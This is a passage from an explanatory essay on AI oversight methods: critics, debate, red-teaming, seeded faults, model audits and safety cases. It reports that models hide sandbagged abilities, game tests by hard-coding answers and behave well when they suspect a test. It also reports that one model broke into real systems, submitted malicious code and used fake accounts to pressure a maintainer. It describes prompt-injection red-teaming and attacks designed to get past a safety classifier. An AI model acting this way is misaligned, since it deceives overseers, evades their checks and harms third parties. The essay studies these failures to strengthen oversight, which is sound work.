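Saunders and colleagues, also at OpenAI, asked people to write as many criticisms as they could of summaries of long texts. Some of them also saw eight criticisms written by a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Some summaries contained a subtle flaw that their writers had added on purpose. People found these flaws 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the model's help.

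The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the criticisms valid when reviewers had the model's help and 73% when they did not, so reviewers were not simply accepting whatever the model wrote. Everyone in the experiment was told to search for flaws, so the improvement came from seeing specific suggestions. Still, reviewers with help missed more than half of the planted flaws.

McAleese and colleagues tested criticisms of code two years later. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience with Python, then reviewed the code, spending about 50 minutes on each piece. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the bugs than these reviewers did. If anything, the comparison favored the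 reviewers, because the bugs were ones that an AI critic sometimes missed.

The models also reported more bugs that did not exist. A critic that made more claims was more likely both to catch a given bug and to raise a false alarm. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, they caught about as many problems as CriticGPT did alone, with fewer false alarms. They often deleted its comments but seldom added their own, so they contributed mainly by rejecting wrong claims. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people with CriticGPT's help outperformed people without it 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

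McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on training answers that one person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person who read the criticism agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without a criticism to read, a second person gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. CriticGPT may have helped people see flaws, but it also selected which answers they reviewed, so the two figures don't show how much each effect contributed.

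### How many false alarms are worth it?

OpenAI later built a code reviewer for everyday use. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that they accepted a somewhat lower detection rate in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that bothers them too often. They judge a comment by its expected value:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

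Suppose that catching a real bug saves two hours, checking a comment takes 15 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 15. A comment with a 50% chance of being correct then saves an average of 60 − 15 − 7.5 = 37.5 minutes, while one with a 20% chance loses three (24 − 15 − 12 = −3). But if catching the bug would save 100 hours, even a comment with a 1% chance of being correct saves about half an hour on average. A reviewer tuned for everyday programming may therefore fail to report an unlikely but disastrous fault that somebody ought to check.

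Programmers at OpenAI change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This suggests many comments are useful, though a programmer may also make a harmless change to satisfy the reviewer. If teams start treating a review with no comments as a guarantee of safety, as Trębacz and colleagues warn they could, programmers would be back to approving by default.

### Help that makes people repeat the AI's mistakes

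Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate, focusing on sentences that an AI fact-checker had rated with low confidence. Some people saw only the web pages and quotations the fact-checker had found, while others also saw its reasoning and verdict.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people a model's two most likely answers to difficult questions, with an explanation of each. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception and recognising unsafe plans. The researchers tried showing people three possible answers, and also tried splitting a question into smaller ones with many of the answers already filled in.

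The table shows how each kind of help changed people's accuracy, in percentage points, depending on whether the AI itself was right.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence without a verdict (Jain and colleagues) | +8.0 | +2.5 |
| Two possible answers (Xu and colleagues) | +17.4 | +5.3 |
| Three possible answers (Shi and colleagues) | +7.3 | −16.1 |
| Smaller questions, mostly answered (Shi and colleagues) | +11.5 | −14.4 |

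All four kinds of help improved accuracy when the AI was right. None reliably improved it when the AI was wrong, and the two small gains in the last column could be due to chance. The losses were large. On the questions that one model got wrong, people answered 36.7% correctly without help but only 20.6% after seeing three possible answers. Shi and colleagues did not assign people to these conditions at random, so other differences between the groups may explain some of the drop.

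People often failed to pick the right answer even when it was in front of them. When the model's first choice was wrong but another answer on the list was right, people choosing from the list picked the right one 11% of the time in a set of questions about lying and 16% of the time in a set about values. Choosing at random would have been right at least a third of the time. The researchers had shuffled the answers and hidden which one was the model's first choice, so people were not just taking the first one. Perhaps the model explained its first choice more persuasively.

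Help can also stop being useful as people improve. When Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment with more practiced participants, the evidence no longer made a difference. Showing participants the full reasoning with a verdict and confidence score now made them less accurate than giving them no help.

These kinds of help gave people an answer to adopt or material to read, whereas CriticGPT gave them a fault to check. The experiments did not include a group that saw only criticisms, so they can't show whether criticisms work better than the other kinds of help. They do show why an increase in overall accuracy can be misleading, since people may score higher by copying the AI when it is right, even though they catch fewer of its mistakes.

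People may also notice a mistake without acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. But they changed their own ratings almost as often after seeing a correct AI rating (17%) as after seeing a wrong one (21%).

### Debate as a search for the other side's mistake

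A person who reads a criticism may be unable to tell whether it is right. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate in front of a judge, with each defending a different answer and trying to expose mistakes in the other's case. They argued that lying convincingly should be harder than refuting a lie.

Suppose one debater claims that a 60-page lease lets the tenant leave with a month's notice. The other replies that clause 14 requires three months, and the first answers that clause 31 exempts this tenant. The judge can settle the dispute by reading those two clauses, because each debater had a reason to find the clause that undermined the other's claim.

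The debaters search for counterexamples on the judge's behalf. If one debater finds no mistake in the other's case, the judge has to estimate how likely that debater was to find a mistake if there was one, as the analysts did for the search for Flight 447's beacons.

Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) tested debate with questions about short stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 60% without it. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Much of this gain could come from hearing what was in the story. An experiment by Julian Michael and colleagues (2023), with people as debaters, is a fairer test of whether an opponent helps, because it compared debate with hearing from a single adviser who could also read the story. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from the adviser.

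In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technical developments, without giving them any hidden text. One debate was about whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or had only supported exploratory research. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words, and the judges were people without expertise in the subject.

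Judges chose the correct answer from two options 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% of the time afterwards. Other people heard from a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The researchers conclude that debate helps, unlike a single adviser.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because the debate group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had 92 people and the other had 80, so their final scores of 57.6% and 48.8% could easily differ by chance. Another group's accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read a debate, which points in the same direction, but the gain was not statistically reliable once the researchers allowed for the number of tests they had run. Discussing the debate with other judges afterward did not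 raise accuracy further.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a smaller effect for claims about COVID-19. Debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3.

Two other experiments tried simpler versions. In one condition of their fact-checking experiment, Jain and colleagues showed people one AI argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was not. People did about as well as without help, whether the fact-checker's own verdict was right or wrong. They may have ignored both arguments. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 192 people answer hard questions while talking to a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall.

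That may be a good trade-off if catching the model's mistakes matters more than the average score. The result also suggests that people need an argument against the model's answer to reconsider it. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants did their own research online instead and became more confident in the system's answers, even the wrong ones.

Debate has worked less consistently with AI judges. Carro and colleagues found that it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could be due to chance, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. People judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own, so they may be suited to judging debates, but a weak model may follow whichever argument sounds better.

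### When neither side can find the flaw

The main objection to debate comes from Christiano, who helped propose it, and Beth Barnes. In 2020 they described the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can make a long argument that contains a flaw, and the honest debater may know the flaw exists but be unable to locate it.

For example, suppose a debater claims that 8,051 is prime, meaning that only 1 and 8,051 divide it. If it had any other divisors, at least one would be below its square root, about 89.7. The debater therefore claims that there are no divisors from 2 to 30, none from 31 to 60 and none from 61 to 89. The opponent replies that 83 × 97 = 8,051, and the judge can check this with one multiplication.

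Now suppose the number has 600 digits and is the product of two large primes. The dishonest debater divides the possible divisors into a thousand ranges and claims that each range contains none. Exactly one of these claims is false. The opponent can quickly establish with the Miller–Rabin test that the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the divisors and there is no known fast method of finding them, so the opponent knows that a counterexample exists but can't produce it. Questioning the dishonest debater won't help, because the debater doesn't know which claim is false either. If the judge could check one range chosen at random, they would have a one in a thousand chance of picking the false claim.

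In this case, the judge could accept the quick test's result. The worry is about questions that have no such test, where the judge sees a thousand plausible steps and an opponent who can't find a flaw in any of them.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes different rules. One debater, the prover, still breaks the question into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, now gives each claim a probability instead of having to name the false one. In the example, the estimator could give each of the thousand claims a 99.9% chance of being true. The prover can't show that any of these estimates is wrong, because it doesn't know where the divisor is. But the number is prime only if all thousand claims are true, so a small doubt about each is enough to undermine the conclusion.

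This solution only guarantees that an honest debater can win when there is an honest argument whose conclusion survives small errors in the estimates. In a long chain of reasoning where every step has to hold, small doubts add up even if the reasoning is correct.

Another proposal, from *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), is to have people judge a criticism of a criticism when they can't judge the original answer. The paper reports that this helped in experiments with people, and suggests that each further level of criticism shifts their attention from details to general principles. That could make the task easier, but it also takes people further from the specific line they could have checked themselves.

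Researchers have begun to use debate to train models as well as to judge their answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one player proposes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies and an AI judge decides. Carro and colleagues describe the result as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. They also cite an experiment in which the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

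The difference in ability between the judge and the AI also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier research that compared four kinds of oversight game. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability, but all four games succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

### Can AI models find counterexamples?

Critics and debaters are useful only if they can find real flaws. In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can do this, using 324 faulty programs that people had submitted to programming competitions. A model received the problem and a faulty program, and had to produce an input on which the program fails.

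The researchers could check each answer automatically. A script first made sure the input followed the problem's rules. They then ran the faulty program and a correct one on that input, and if the outputs differed, it was a counterexample.

The best models rarely found counterexamples. OpenAI's o3-mini found them for about 9% of the faulty programs, though its competition rating implied that it could solve about 49% of the problems itself. Showing it a correct solution hardly helped. DeepSeek-R1 found counterexamples for at most 8.6% of the programs, though it could solve an estimated 44% of the problems.

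The two tasks behind these percentages were not equally hard, so the percentages are weak evidence that machines find it easier to solve a problem than to refute a wrong solution. Sinha and colleagues preferred faulty programs that had passed all of a contest's original tests, and they removed 58 programs that random inputs could break. Half of the remaining programs had passed at least 17 tests. Solving a problem also doesn't require finding somebody else's subtle mistake. The results show that models in early 2025 were poor at finding well-hidden faults, but we can infer little from them about how the models would have done with ordinary ones.

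Trębacz and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion about OpenAI's code reviewer. It caught a large share of the serious faults in their test using only a small fraction of the computation that a model had spent writing the code. They argue that writing a correct program can require a broad search, while showing that a program is wrong may take only a few well-chosen checks. But their test contained only faults that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed. This favoured faults that a model could find, whereas Sinha and colleagues selected faults that were hard to find, so it is not surprising that the two groups disagree.

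The models that Sinha and colleagues tested are well out of date. *CodeHacker* (2026), which uses AI to search for inputs that break competition programs, reports that more advanced reasoning models are clearly better than weaker ones at finding valid counterexamples. Newer models have therefore probably improved, and the 9% should not be taken as a limit.

A test also has to measure the right skill. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes a benchmark with 1,525 programs, all of them faulty. Of these, 1,046 passed the standard tests before another user found an input that broke them. A model that called every program faulty would get every verdict right without finding a counterexample. The researchers therefore require the model to supply an input that makes the program fail, and they built a second benchmark that also contains correct programs.

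### AI models that check proofs

Anyone can run a program on a failing input, but there may be no comparable check when a model writes an informal proof about an open problem, and the verifier is often another model. In *VIVA LA VIDA*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) studied such a system, which tried to solve an open problem about sending messages while an adversary erases part of the conversation. Researchers knew that the largest share of the conversation that can be lost is between 3/5 and 2/3, but not its exact value.

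Twelve attempted proofs reached three verifiers, based on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a proof needed approval from all three. Gemini approved three attempts that GPT rejected, and described one of them as "mathematically rigorous, complete". With Gemini as the only verifier, the system would have announced a solution three times. No expert examined those three attempts, so it isn't certain that Gemini was wrong each time, but the researchers report no progress on the problem.

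Requiring all three to agree didn't make the system reliable either. In ten of the twelve cases, the Claude verifier returned an error or an answer that the software couldn't read, and the system recorded this as a rejection, so it would have rejected even a perfect proof. The runs finished normally, so nothing alerted the researchers to the fault. They could have found it by submitting a proof they knew to be correct, much as airports test screeners with images of guns.

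The system also misused the criticisms. It collected useful intermediate results for later attempts, and took 24 of its 93 new entries from reviews of rejected proofs. A reviewer might have worked out a value only to show that a proof contradicted itself, but the system stored the value as a standalone result. Later attempts retrieved 21 of these 24 entries without the arguments the reviewers had criticised.

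## What can be concluded when a red team finds nothing?

Red-teaming is an organised attempt by people or machines to make a system fail before others do. The organisers decide beforehand which kinds of failure are in scope, what counts as a success, and how much time and access the red team gets. Some red teams can only send messages to a model, as any user can, while others may study its inner workings or retrain it.

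Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran an exercise of this kind for Anthropic on Claude Code's auto-mode classifier, the one that outperformed 1,053 human testers. For two weeks, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The attacks covered broad failures, data theft and safety-related threats, and an attack counted as successful if the classifier let it through.

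Anthropic could act on each successful attack. Apollo shared a set of them, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about what it was protecting, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then repeated the test with attacks Anthropic had never seen, because a classifier may learn to block only the examples it was shown.

The new version caught about half of these unseen attacks that the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version missed 12 attacks in 100, the new one would miss about eight, made up of six of those 12 and about two that the old one had caught. Over both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

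The 7% miss rate comes from attacks that Apollo designed to find the classifier's weaknesses. Anthropic describes these attacks as more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The miss rate in everyday use could be lower if real mistakes are easier to catch, or higher if they look more like ordinary work.

### No successes in 720 attempts

The same announcement reports a search that found nothing. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether instructions hidden in web pages and other material could make an agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data. It prepared 72 scenarios and tried each ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode.

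If 720 independent attempts all fail, the upper bound on the success rate is about 0.4%, by the rule of three. But the ten attempts at each scenario are likely to turn out alike. If they always did, there would be only 72 independent attempts, and the bound would be about 4%. Both figures apply only to attacks like these, which their designers had refined against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. A real attacker could refine attacks against the model they were attacking.

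A red team can also find nothing because its attacks are weak or its equipment is broken. There is evidence against both explanations here, since the same attacks succeeded 42 times out of 720 against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with an automatic reviewer, and 137 times without one.

The test is good evidence that the latest Claude models resist these attacks, but almost no evidence that auto mode adds protection. With auto mode switched off, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded, which is about two in 2,160 if the average covers the same three models. Auto mode could hardly lower that rate.

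### Planting faults to measure the search

Seeded faults can show how much a search is likely to miss. Suppose a company plants 20 faults in a program and hands it to testers, who find 15 of them along with 30 real ones. They have found 75% of the planted faults. If they are equally good at finding real faults, those 30 are 75% of the total, so there were 40 and ten remain. If testers find *s* of *S* planted faults and *n* real ones, the estimated number of real faults remaining is

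*n* × (*S* − *s*) / *s*

The estimate is rough when few faults are planted. Finding 15 of 20 planted faults is compatible with a true detection rate from about 51% to 91%, which would leave between 3 and 29 real faults undiscovered.

If the testers find no real faults, the formula gives zero whether they found 19 of the planted faults or only one. It is more useful to work out how many real faults they could have missed. If they find each fault independently with probability *d*, they miss all *k* real faults with probability (1 − *d*)ᵏ. The last column of this table gives the largest *k* for which that probability is at least 5%.

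| Planted faults found | Chance of missing a given real fault | Real faults that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 10% | 1 |
| 15 of 20 | 25% | 2 |
| 10 of 20 | 50% | 4 |
| 4 of 20 | 80% | 13 |
| 1 of 20 | 95% | 58 |

All of this assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. If the testers in the first example find 75% of the planted faults but only 30% of the real ones, the 30 real faults they found come from a total of 100, and 70 remain instead of 10. People can plant only the faults they think of, as with the images of guns projected at airports.

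Failures that an organisation already knows about can serve the same purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given them access. The search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a fourth because Anthropic had left out a set of transcripts. Anthropic noticed the omission while gathering records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

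Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. Finding all four is reassuring, but a search that detects only 47% of incidents would do so about 5% of the time. All four also came from tests built by the same partner, so they may resemble one another more than they resemble an undiscovered incident.

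### Altering a program to test its tests

Groce's method of making small changes to a program and seeing whether the checks detect them is an easy way to plant many faults. In *How Verified (or Tested) is My Code?*, Groce, Ahmed and colleagues applied it to a sorting program they had found online. They made 81 altered versions, six of which would not compile, and used a model checker to examine the other 75 on every possible list up to a given length.

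| Longest list checked | Altered versions that passed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | under 1.5 minutes |
| 2 | 26 | 13 minutes |
| 3 | 8 | 33 minutes |

The model checker took less than a second to report that the original program was correct for lists of up to two numbers. That report was weak evidence, because about a third of the altered versions passed the same check. Extending the check to lists of four would have caught one more version, but it took nearly nine hours.

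Groce and colleagues therefore looked at the remaining eight versions. Two of the changes didn't affect what the program did, and five affected comparisons in ways that might not matter. The eighth was serious because it copied one number over another instead of swapping them, so a list of three numbers could come back with one number missing and another repeated. The check missed this because it required only that the output be in order. They corrected the check by also counting how often a value appears before and after sorting.

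The original program did not lose numbers, so searching it for failures would never have exposed this gap in the check. The overall detection rate, 67 of 75, would not have exposed it either. After a seeded test, studying the faults that the search missed can be more useful than calculating the share it found.

### Hiding a behaviour in a model

Researchers can plant faults in a language model by training it to behave badly and hide that behavior. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered this objective. The exercise did not include harmless models designed to arouse suspicion, so it showed little about false alarms.

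In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the task harder. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, which could make a dangerous model look safe. Three or four researchers prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The organisers could use the password to prove that these models had the ability. The other three were harmless, but some had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

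A second group of three or four researchers had to work out which models were sandbagging. To win outright, they had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that any harmless model was. They also had to give evidence that a referee could follow.

The red team first had 160 person-hours to question the models and examine their inner workings, but could not retrain them. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly identifying all three harmless models as sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, it classified two correctly, slightly fewer than tossing a coin for each model would get right on average. The sandbaggers were hard to recognise because they had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers, so their poor results looked genuine.

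Retraining clearly succeeded in one case, when a single correct example from the test was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbaggers. It sometimes improved harmless models too, so it can't reliably identify a sandbagger, though it is a promising way to stop sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues warn that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that hides its ability to pursue its own goals.

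Anthropic had a much better result when it tested its own auditing methods. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and added two harmless ones. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who audits Anthropic's models before release then had two hours to study the results, and identified all five correctly.

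The agent's summary and scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual conversations contained clear evidence against the other two, but the agent lost it when combining thousands of conversations. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. These saboteurs had not learned to hide what they were doing, which probably explains much of the difference from the sandbagging exercise. The people, tools and planted faults also differed.

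Five models are too few to give a useful detection rate. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator questioned each model repeatedly, with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour per attempt. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation and 58.0% with the best tool, which used another model to write many varied texts for the tested model to continue.

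These averages combine very different results. Through ordinary conversation, the investigator discovered an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but it succeeded in only one of 16 on a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. With the best tool, it succeeded on that model in 15 of 16. But on the models that were hardest to audit, no tool improved the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. An earlier agent, described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found seven of ten planted behaviours, and that figure also depends on which behaviours were planted.

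The investigator in AuditBench had some advantages that a real auditor lacks. It knew that every model had a planted behaviour, so it never had to conclude that a model had none, and nine wrong guesses did not count against it. Even so, it often failed to think of the right hypothesis. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it was easy to check whether evidence supported a hypothesis but hard to pick the right one from many possibilities. One model, for example, cheated on programming problems by writing the answers to the test cases into its code. A tool pointed the investigator towards the format of such problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

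### When a model recognises the test

A language model, unlike an ordinary program, may recognise that it is being tested. In one test by Treutlein and colleagues, an employee pressed a saboteur model to release another model without permission. In its reasoning, the saboteur referred to its hidden goal and considered that the request might be a test. If so, refusing could win it trust and more freedom to do damage later. It refused, and an auditor who saw only its actions would have recorded good behaviour.

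Suppose a test has a 90% chance of exposing a dangerous model that doesn't recognise it as a test. If the model recognises the test 80% of the time and behaves well whenever it does, the chance of exposing it falls to 18%. For a model with a 20% prior probability of being dangerous, a clean result then lowers that probability to 17%, compared with 2.4% if the model never recognised the test.

A model can also believe it is in a test when its actions affect real people. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. In nine of the 43 runs, the model acted beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment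 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the most serious case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted. If such attacks occur in one in 43 runs on average, another 43 runs would have had about a 36% chance of containing none. In that case, AISI could have reported that nothing so serious had occurred.

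*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) studied the model in simulated copies of the original test. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its reasons did not support this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

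Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Excusing a failure in a simulation because the model thought nothing was at stake is risky. In the July incident, the model believed the same thing, but its actions affected a real maintainer.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models did better in these tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or awareness of being evaluated. Better training should also improve the models' behaviour in use, but if they did better because they knew they were being evaluated, they may behave worse as soon as they believe the work is real. More clean runs of the same test can't settle this, because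 we would expect them under either explanation.

### Safety cases and the reasons they might be wrong

A developer may use clean test results as evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long used safety cases for aircraft and other dangerous systems, but critics say that writing one encourages people to look for evidence that the system is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people responsible for the Nimrod's safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for about 30 years.

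Nancy Leveson, an expert on system safety, recommends trying to show that a system is *unsafe*. Defenders of safety cases reply that a good one already includes this effort. Whoever writes one has to list defeaters, which are specific reasons a step in the argument might be wrong, and answer each one or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

Google DeepMind, for example, published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. To do so, the model would need to understand its own situation and be as good as the best humans at acting unnoticed. Tests suggested that it lacked these abilities.

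Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on this argument and followed Leveson's advice. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepMind had listed important defeaters but had neither measured their risks nor explained why those risks were acceptable. The reviewers recommend making individual assessments before discussing them or reading the developer's own, to avoid being steered by the developer or by one another.

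They also looked for counterexamples to the premises, one of which was that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. In two incidents, severe harm occurred without anyone having to act in secret. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, an error in new software made the trading firm Knight Capital send more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lose over $460 million.

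The CrowdStrike outage refutes the premise as written. Knight Capital's loss does not, because it was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, so DeepMind could exclude them by restricting the premise to people who cause harm deliberately. But it would then need evidence that oversight stops such people, and the reviewers found that it had offered little more than an analogy.

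The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on the chosen tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked dangerous abilities in use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, and it was unclear what tools and accumulated information the model would have once employees used it.

Some of the same researchers then tried to build a better argument in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). They imagine a company that wants an AI agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. The company's safety case at first assumed, as DeepMind had, that oversight works as well on AI systems as on human employees. The researchers withdrew this assumption because it wasn't tied to anything measurable, and they held that an argument that cannot fail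 does not help the case.

They replaced it with a claim about seeded faults, which are harmful changes that an adversary plants in the code. The company's checks must catch at least a stated share of these faults without raising more false alarms than its programmers can handle. The adversary writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer, has read all the code, knows the review process, and can spread an attack over many small changes, but cannot alter the systems that run the checks.

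The new claim also changed the list of ten defeaters. Four of them, such as the objection that an agent may write more code than people can read, no longer applied because the argument no longer depended on a human reviewer being able to outwit the agent. Three concerned timing and received separate answers. For instance, an updated agent may only propose changes until it passes the checks again. The researchers left sandbagging out of this part of the argument because the checks examine the code an agent writes and do not rely on its test results.

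A single experiment could now prove the claim about oversight wrong, but nobody has run it. The company is fictional, the share of harmful changes that oversight must catch has not been set, and nearly all the evidence is still marked "to be gathered". If the company chose 99%, it would have to plant about 300 harmful changes and catch every one to support the claim with 95% confidence.

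## When should an approval be replaced by a search for a counterexample?

Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands when they only had to approve or reject them. They might have caught more if asked to find what was wrong with each command. Nobody appears to have tested this directly by asking one group to approve or reject a set of agent actions and another to find faults in the same set. The case for replacing approval with a search for faults therefore rests on similar experiments with code reviewers and auditors.

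### The nearest experiments

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) showed 150 people, most of them experienced developers, the same 160 lines of code for registering website users. The code had two security flaws. It wrote the user's password to a log file if the database returned an error, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break. One group received no special instructions. Another learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a software vulnerability.

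| Flaw | Found by 33 people without special instructions | Found by 41 people told to look for security issues |
|---|---|---|
| Password in the log file | 3% | 46% |
| MD5 | 21% | 61% |

The instruction roughly tripled the share of people who found the MD5 flaw. Braz and colleagues say it made people eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Two more groups that received a security checklist with the same instruction did not do reliably better than the group given the instruction alone.

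The group without special instructions was doing an ordinary code review, which already involves looking for problems, so people who only have to click "yes" might do even worse. But the special instructions also named a kind of fault, and someone checking an agent's action may not know what kind to expect. The comparison doesn't count false alarms. Of the 522 people who opened the experiment, 357 never finished it, which could have distorted the results if one set of instructions led more people to quit than another.

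The instruction to look for security issues directed people's attention but could not give them knowledge they lacked. Nine people in the uninstructed group said they missed the password flaw because they were focusing on something other than security. Those who received the instruction most often said they missed MD5 because they didn't know enough about it.

In an earlier experiment, Braz and colleagues told developers after a first review that the code contained a vulnerability and invited them to look again (*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, 2021). They report that a significant number of those who had missed it then found it. No group looked twice without the warning, so the second look may account for some of the improvement.

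In *Does Assertion Framing Affect Professional Skepticism?*, Fukukawa and Mock (2010) gave 61 auditors the same case and changed only the wording of the task. Some judged whether a company's accounts receivable were "fairly presented", and others whether they were "not fairly presented". The negative wording generally led auditors to see a greater risk of error.

In *Effects of Procedure Frame, Procedure Verifiability, and Audit Efficiency Pressure*, Maksymov, Nelson and Kinney (2012) had 49 auditors plan the hours for 15 checks on the value of a property. The auditors planned 23% more time when the instructions were to check whether things were *not* as they should be. The effect was about three times as large for checks whose quality would be hard for a supervisor to verify. Most auditors said the wording would not affect them.

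Neither experiment measured whether auditors found more errors. Researchers could use Anthropic's method to answer that question for agents. They would show all testers the same commands, randomly assigning some to review them for approval and others to look for faults. They would also have to count how often each group objected to harmless commands.

### One action, two tasks

Suppose an online shop's coding agent has written a script to delete customer accounts unused for three years. An ordinary approval prompt shows the command to the employee who asked for the script, and the employee clicks "allow" or "deny".

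In the redesigned task, the reviewer is a colleague who neither asked for the script nor guided the agent. She receives a written claim, "This script deletes no account with an order in the past three years", and a copy of the shop's data. Her job is to find an account that makes the claim false. She might proceed like this:

1. She reads how the script decides that an account is unused, and sees that it looks at the date of the last login.
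2. She asks herself who could place an order without logging in, and thinks of customers who order by phone.
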